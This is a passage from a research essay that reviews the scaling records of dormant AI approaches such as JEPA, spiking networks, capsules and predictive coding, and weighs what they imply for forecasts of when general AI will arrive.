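| JEPA | 2022 | In active development since 2022 | 8-billion-parameter predictor | Plans about 15 times faster than a pixel predictor; no competitive results on language | 2, or 3 if DINO counts | Image encoders, if DINO counts |
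| Hybrids | 1990 | 2024 | The leading companies' coding agents | Ahead in olympiad geometry in 2024, level at the 2025 olympiad | 3 | Search, software tools, proof checkers |

Wang and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to choose an action when planning, compared with about four minutes for a pixel generator.

### Small successes that fade

Capsule networks and strictly local learning rules did well on small images but much worse on ImageNet, and predictive coding seemed to follow the same pattern until 2026. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) reports that capsules do not scale but still have the best scores on toy datasets that test unfamiliar viewpoints.

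The evidence on spiking networks depends on how researchers make them. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) converted four sizes of GPT-2 to spiking networks and compared their output with that of the original models. The share of matching characters fell from 88.3% for the smallest model to 71.8% for the largest.

Training from scratch gave the opposite trend. Saunders and colleagues used RWKV, a recurrent design, so they split the gap to the transformer into two parts. The part caused by RWKV stayed at about 0.16 at every budget, while the part caused by spikes shrank from 0.34 to 0.23, or by about 0.075 for each tenfold increase in computation. If that trend continued, spikes would stop reducing accuracy at around 10²² operations, far fewer than a leading language model uses. But another fit in the same paper estimates that these spiking models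 could never reach a loss below about 2.7, and the transformer had already reached 2.67. That fit is weak evidence because it has five adjustable parameters for 19 data points. The two extrapolations conflict, and only larger runs can decide between them.

Claims that these ideas match standard models at small scale also need checking. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* reports that a spiking model with a billion parameters nearly matched a larger Qwen model on common-sense tests, scoring 43.6% against 44.3% while using 17% of the energy. Random guessing would score about 42% on those tests.

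JEPA is an exception to this pattern. In Zholus and colleagues' study, prediction error fell as models grew, along a curve that held beyond the sizes used to fit it, and success on robot tasks rose. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident. The predictors scaled predictably with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder but not with the older V-JEPA 2.

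Hybrids that rely on exact logic break down on long problems, while those that use a prover only to check a large model's steps have scaled well. Evolution strategies went from small control tasks to language models but still need far too much compute for pretraining. Continual backpropagation has not had a large test. Active inference has had few, which *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of scaling it to large environments. The pattern clearly fits only capsule networks and strictly local rules, so it does not hold for old ideas in general.

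### Returning to backpropagation

Al Mubasher and Awad call a second pattern the forward-backward disconnect. Researchers have found many new ways for a network to compute, including attention, spikes and settling, but the largest systems of nearly every kind still learn by backpropagation or something closely derived from it.

Predictive coding, local rules and spiking networks each began as a departure from standard practice and scaled by moving back towards it. Kerjan and colleagues' results on predictive coding show one way this helps. On CIFAR-100, it made little difference whether they fixed the network's output to the label or only nudged it towards the label. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, nudging did significantly better, but only with cross-entropy, the loss that LLM developers use. The usual recipe for predictive coding fixes the output, which leaves no choice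 of loss and so had ruled out cross-entropy.

Capsule networks, JEPA, continual learning and most hybrids fall outside the pattern because they used backpropagation from the start. Evolution strategies are a partial exception because they skip the backward pass, but they estimate the same kind of gradient, and their best results start from models already trained with backpropagation. AXIOM uses no backpropagation and is the smallest system in the table.

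### What companies absorbed

Companies have adopted parts of four ideas: the evolutionary loop, updates from user data, symbolic tools and, if DINO counts, an image encoder. All of these can work beside or around a network that learns in the ordinary way. Predictive coding, local rules and spikes would have to replace something inside the network, which is harder to try and to undo.

Capsules are not among the absorbed ideas, because attention did not come from them. If anything, capsule researchers borrowed from attention. *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) describes its routing method as a new kind of attention mechanism.

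### Famous champions

A famous champion attracts money. In December 2025 LeCun's company was seeking €500 million before it had launched, which Fortune (2025) read as a sign of investors' confidence in his vision. It is less clear whether a champion keeps an idea alive. Interest in capsules faded once Hinton moved on, and Friston's reputation did not save VERSES AI. Spiking networks and neuroevolution have lasted for decades in universities and chip companies without one dominant figure. Marcus has argued for hybrids longer and more loudly than almost anyone, but the convincing evidence for them came from systems that Google DeepMind built.

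### When the idea itself is at fault

Capsule networks are the best example of an idea that failed because of its own flaws, at least as built. Mitterreiter and colleagues think the 2017 design most likely cannot scale beyond toy problems, because the parse tree that justifies it never forms. *Vanishing Activations* attributes the failure to capsules that do not activate, but suggests that a repaired version could compete with vision transformers, which need a lot of data. Nobody has built that version. Strictly local learning rules also look unsuited to hard tasks, because they cannot assign credit across layers.

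Predictive coding works, so this explanation does not fit it. Its stable versions compute almost the same weight changes as backpropagation, but take longer. Rate-coded spiking networks have a similar problem, since an ordinary network with rounded numbers can reproduce them. Both ideas are redundant on today's hardware, not wrong, and better chips or more money would not make them more intelligent.

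### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main modern example is capsule networks, based on the difficulty Barham and Isard had in running them. An older example is LISP and Prolog, programming languages that favoured symbolic AI while neural networks lacked suitable chips. She acknowledges that the claim is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different machines.

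Mince (2023) later measured part of the effect in *The Grand Illusion*, finding that popular machine-learning software can lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved to another type of hardware, and that some of the remaining functions become unusably slow. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore faces extra work before running the first experiment.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that this does not show the losing ideas were good. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says that concentrating on what runs well can speed up progress, though it may lock in the wrong design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers who believe in an idea to write algorithms for new chips before the chips are common, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them.

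The nine records allow a rough test of whether an idea loses only because its operations run slowly. If so, it should do as well as its rivals when both perform the same number of operations. Spiking language models fail this test, because Saunders and colleagues found that they had higher losses at equal operation counts. They could still save energy on the right chip, where a spike's addition takes less energy than a multiplication, but that saving depends on neurons firing rarely. In these models, the share of neurons that fired rose towards 36% during training. Yan and colleagues had put the break-even rate at about 30% for a network with a single time step, which is roughly how these models process each token.

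The hardware lottery doesn't explain the record of capsules either, since routing added little even on small images, where speed was no obstacle. Nor does it explain the records of JEPA and evolution strategies. RoboJEPA's predictor is a transformer and evolution strategies mostly need forward passes, and graphics chips run both well. The explanation is most plausible for equilibrium propagation, which is slow because digital chips have to simulate the network settling. Kerjan and colleagues suspect that the training method is sound and that simulated physical networks have scaled badly because of their own limits. If so, the missing piece is a better physical network, which no chip designer has yet.

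### Money since 2025

Recent funding partly tests the view that these ideas lacked only money and effort. Besides LeCun's $1.03 billion, David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round according to Fortune (2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's investors Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns endlessly from its own experience with no pretraining, which makes the company the well-funded project closest to Sutton's programme. Naveen Rao's Unconventional AI raised $475 million at a $4.5 billion valuation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation*.

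It is too early for these companies to have proved anything, and their results would be a biased test anyway, because investors choose ideas that already look promising. Older records are more informative. Capsule networks stalled despite having Google's resources for years. JEPA improved steadily as Meta spent more on it, which supports the explanation that a lack of money had held it back.

The best evidence of neglect comes from neuroevolution. Qiu and colleagues say researchers had largely overlooked evolution strategies for fine-tuning language models because many believed the method could not scale. It worked when they tried it on models with billions of parameters, though a later group found it no better than reinforcement learning on most tasks. Predictive coding also improved quickly once a few groups concentrated on network depth. Its best error rate on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced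 version with 200 classes, fell from 58.9% in 2024 to 44.7% in 2025, and the full-size ImageNet result followed a year later. Small teams did this work, so a lack of researchers had probably held the idea back more than a lack of large-scale funding.

### Cost, realism and missing abilities

The nine ideas differ most in their aims. Spiking networks are now mainly an attempt to cut costs. Predictive coding and local learning rules began as attempts at biological realism, but their advocates increasingly look for hardware on which a brain-like rule would be cheaper. If these three ideas succeed, they may provide the same abilities for less money. In *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025), Rao makes the same cost argument for analogue chips, contrasting the brain's 20 watts with data centres that take 4% of the electricity on the US grid.

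Each of the other six is meant to supply something that today's systems supposedly lack. Capsules were meant to recognise objects from new angles, and hybrids to reason reliably. Advocates of active inference say that it handles goals and uncertainty in one calculation, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has no principled way to resolve uncertainty about whether its reward is the right one (*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, 2026). *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) notes, though, that the two approaches often perform about equally on standard benchmarks. Neuroevolution is meant to produce open-ended invention, continual learning to let systems keep learning while in use, and JEPA to let them plan in the physical world.

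Only these six bear on the claim that general intelligence needs a neglected idea, and rival methods have supplied some of what these ideas were meant to provide. Vision transformers recognise objects well without a parse tree, and language models reached gold-medal scores at an olympiad without using a symbolic engine during the contest. Neither the old ideas nor their rivals have yet matched people at learning on the job or acting in the physical world.

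## What the record says about timelines to general AI

People who argue that AGI is far off claim that today's methods lack an ingredient, that the ingredient is an old idea nobody has made work at scale, and that old ideas take decades to mature. Many researchers accept the first claim. The nine records give less support to the other two, and even all three together don't imply a date for AGI.

### How many researchers think an ingredient is missing

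Over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Fortune (2025). The accompanying report, by 24 experienced researchers, lists several weaknesses in today's systems, including long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world, according to The Decoder. Continual learning and JEPA are attempts to fix some of these weaknesses.

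AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in companies. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the three-quarters figure may come from a smaller, self-selected group.

The survey result is also dated, because work on the report ended in spring 2025, before OpenAI's models went from 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in little more than a year. That improvement doesn't prove the respondents wrong, since developers changed their training methods as well as adding computation, but it shows that systems can gain an ability they lacked a year earlier. The result is also compatible with general AI arriving soon, because the three-quarters who doubted that scaling alone would succeed could include people who expect the missing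 idea to turn up within a year.

### Whether the ingredient is one of the old ideas

An idea can supply a missing ingredient of general intelligence only if it promises a new ability. The most likely candidates are continual learning, JEPA, open-ended evolution and some richer form of symbolic knowledge.

Of the AAAI respondents who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, while 38.2% put the minimum at a quarter or less. Only 35% of those who answered on embodied AI thought artificial evolution was a promising route to embodied AI.

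Steven Byrnes accepts that an ingredient is missing but doubts that anyone has published it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out. He reasons that it must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small. He also reasons that it must be very general, because the brain that evolved on the African savannah went on, without modification, to invent farming, science and computers.

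Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's six or so layers do. Some come with simulations, which Byrnes calls unimpressive toy models. He reasons that if a theory were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does everything the cortex does. Nobody has done this with predictive coding. If Byrnes is right, we can learn little from the waiting times of published ideas about the wait for the idea that matters.

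### Two biased lists

The usual evidence that old ideas take decades to succeed is the 23-year rise of the convolutional network. People tell that story because it ended well. Plenty of other methods from 1989 never came back, and few people write about them. Looking only at famous revivals therefore makes revival seem normal, and makes the wait for ideas that succeeded seem typical of all ideas.

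The list of nine dormant ideas has the opposite bias, because an idea that fully succeeds is no longer dormant and drops off the list. A similar list made in 2005 would probably have included convolutional networks, and reinforcement learning is missing from this one because it succeeded. The number of listed ideas that have become central to leading systems will therefore always be zero, whatever the true success rate of old ideas.

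The list is also biased in favor of dormant ideas in one respect. Each of the nine still has advocates, while ideas that everybody dropped appear neither among the nine nor among the famous revivals. A fair estimate would need a list compiled at some past date, say every neural network method published in 1990, and a record of what became of each. Nobody seems to have made such a record.

### Sleeping beauties

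In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies citations, coined the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a lot. He set cut-offs for how long a paper was rarely cited, how few citations it received in that time, and how many it received afterward. About 0.01% of the papers published across science in a year met them, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*.

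Ke, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the somewhat arbitrary cut-offs with a score in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For each year in between, they divide the paper's shortfall from the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then add up the results. A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year scores 0, while one with no citations for ten years and then 20 in a single year scores 90.

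The scores varied widely and continuously, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues also found no way to predict when a dormant paper would attract attention, according to *Like Sleeping Beauty, some research lies dormant for decades, study finds* (2015). Delayed recognition is therefore more common than the figure of one in 10,000 suggests, but its frequency depends on the cutoff.

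This offers little encouragement to researchers whose papers have been forgotten. Co-author Filippo Radicchi told Nature in 2015 that a paper with no citations after ten years would probably never get any.

Citation studies are an imperfect guide to the nine ideas, because researchers never forgot them. Researchers constantly cite Hebb's rule and capsule networks, but they lack versions that work at scale. *Kissed by a prince* (Physics Today, 2015) describes a closer parallel in physics papers that lay dormant for decades until an advance in experimental technique revived them. Advances in computation revived convolutional networks in the same way, but not capsules.

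### An illustrative calculation

The nine records can still produce a number, and working it out shows how little such a number is worth. Take the founding dates in the comparison table and count the years from each to 2026. Hebb's rule contributes 77 years and JEPA only 4, and the total is 279 idea-years. Dividing the number of past revivals by 279 gives a yearly rate, r. Nine ideas over the next ten years make 90 idea-years, so if revivals are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one is:

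P = 1 − e^(−90r)

With two past revivals, r is 2/279, or 0.0072, and P is 48%. With no past revivals, the formula would give a revival zero probability, so the strictest row below uses half an event, a common statistical convention.

| What counts as a revival | Ideas that qualify | Events | Chance within ten years | The same, with JEPA dated to 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea becomes central to the leading systems | None | 0.5 | 15% | 14% |
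| Part of the idea is in wide use | Neuroevolution, hybrids | 2 | 48% | 44% |
| As above, but batch updates from users and DINO also count | Neuroevolution, hybrids, continual learning, JEPA | 4 | 72% | 69% |
| The idea matches the methods of its day on some task | All except JEPA | 8 | 92% | 90% |

The last column dates JEPA from the Siamese network, which raises the total to 308 idea-years and changes each answer by at most four percentage points. Changing the definition of a revival moves the answer from 15% to 92%, so the result depends mostly on that definition.

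The formula's assumptions are also false. The ideas are not independent, because they compete for the same researchers and depend on the same chips. The ImageNet network of June 2026 was a success for both predictive coding and equilibrium propagation. If ideas tend to revive together, the chance of at least one revival is lower than the formula implies, because the successes overlap. In the extreme case, where all nine revive or none does, that chance drops from 48% to 7%, the chance for a single idea.

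The constant rate makes the estimate too low, because for most of the 77 years since Hebb's book, nobody had a computer that could have tested his rule on a million photographs. Counting only from 2012, when AlexNet made large networks fashionable, leaves 116 idea-years and raises the 48% to 79%. The two corrections move the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows the size of either.

### From a revival to general AI

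A good estimate of the chance of a revival would not be enough to predict when AGI will arrive. Neuroevolution and hybrids have already revived, in that parts of them are widely used, but AGI did not follow. A future revival could be equally useful without being necessary for AGI, if language models get there another way or an idea outside the nine matters more.

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that even if AGI does need one of the nine, the delay could be short. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they have already built the computing power. A leading company that chose to pursue a new method in 2030 could quickly train it at the scale of a human brain. He expects companies to ignore new methods as long as scaling works. If it stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try existing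 proposals.

The records support part of this. Scaling JEPA predictors and evolution strategies to billions of parameters was fairly easy because existing chips run both well. But a few months is optimistic for an idea that needs different hardware or, like Sutton and Javed's, has to be built in from the start of training. Capsule networks also show that a rich company can try a proposal and make no progress.

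Alexander also estimates how soon a new method might appear, using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. His figures fit a simple version of it. If the last big advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next one is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally big advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. Within ten years, the formula gives a 53% chance of an advance as big as the transformer and a 38% chance of one as big as deep learning.

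This estimate has its own selection problem, because it depends on which landmarks Alexander lists. His list goes directly from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have given even odds that the next advance would come by 1985, but by his dates it came in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so one miss is only weak evidence against it. Adding backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, would make the same forecast look very accurate.

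### Byrnes on an abrupt arrival

Byrnes expects the missing method to arrive with almost no warning. He thinks getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence may take between zero and 30 person-years of work, spread over two years at most. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for LLM-like systems to cross the same gap. Byrnes also guesses that training the new system would take about a thousandth of the computation that LLMs needed in 2022. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²², which is within reach of tens of thousands of groups around the world.

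He thinks LLMs become useful quickly because they learn by imitating human text, but that this also limits them to roughly existing human knowledge. In his view, a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at Go. Anything that could stop it from becoming superhuman would also stop it from learning language or doing useful intellectual work, so once it could do those, little would remain to be done. Until then it would look like probabilistic programming does today, with a few benchmark wins, a few commercial uses and a small group of enthusiasts.

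If Byrnes is right, a dormant idea's weak results are no reassurance that AGI is far off, because the method that leads to AGI would have equally weak results a year or two beforehand. But ideas that never lead anywhere also have weak results, and there are far more of them. A poor record should still lower the odds that any particular idea leads to AGI, though Byrnes's argument keeps those odds above zero.

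A long reply beneath his post disputes that the transition would be abrupt. Its writer expects weaker versions of the new method to come first and developers to combine them with LLMs and with imitation of human data, making the transition more gradual. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. The writer estimates that going from skilled human play at Go to far beyond the best player would take 30 to 300 times more computation, even with a well-adapted system. The basic recipe for an LLM would also fit in a 30-page guide, but turning it into today's models took years of work.

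The nine records support the reply, since predictive coding improved step by step, and when companies adopted parts of old ideas, they added them to existing networks. Byrnes can answer that none of the nine contains the cortex's algorithm, so their slow progress is not evidence of how quickly that algorithm would progress. That answer is consistent, but his forecast then depends on an untested view of the brain.

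### AI systems as researchers

Past lags may also be a poor guide because AI systems now help with the research. Some experts think this will lead to an explosion in capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* devotes a round of questions to that possibility. Alexander expects the field to speed up further once AI systems contribute. Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the next method only in the way that programming libraries and Google helped with earlier ones.

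One of Byrnes's examples now counts against him. In 2025 he cited the Riemann Hypothesis, then unproved, to show that a solution can stay hidden for a long time despite fame and prize money. Alpöge and Claude announced their proof the next year. Because Alpöge contributed, the proof is weak evidence about what an LLM can do alone, but few people would say Claude served only as a search engine.

Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a finished proof. Neural network research also has automatic tests, such as accuracy and loss, but small-scale tests can mislead. A program searching for learning rules on small images would find many that fail on ImageNet. Testing at full size means waiting for large training runs.

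Measured progress is fastest in software work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task that a model can finish at a given success rate, measured in hours of expert human work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest task that any model finished 80% of the time was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The institute's expert panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

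An afternoon's programming is much shorter than the nine years between Whittington and Bogacz's paper and the first good ImageNet result for predictive coding. Faster coding removes only part of the delay. Suppose an idea needs ten years to reach full scale, with half of that time spent writing code and half spent on training runs and deciding what to try. Coding ten times faster would cut the total to five and a half years. Larger savings would require AI systems that choose experiments well or need fewer of them.

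### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

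The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though combining medians like this is only approximate. The definition leaves out physical work, so a system could qualify without the understanding of the physical world that LeCun wants from JEPA. But it could hardly qualify without some way to learn a job, whether by changing its weights or by keeping good notes.

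Forecasters who name a missing ingredient don't give later dates than this panel. Carmack expects AGI around 2030, and Patel's estimate for human-level continual learning works out at 2030 to 2035. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, which means 2030 to 2050. Their definitions differ, and Carmack has a company to promote, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Still, believing that something is missing evidently doesn't lead people to expect AGI only near the end of the century.

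Byrnes adds that he hardly cares whether the answer is 5 years or 25. People routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement, infrastructure and climate change, and he thinks superintelligence deserves at least as much preparation.
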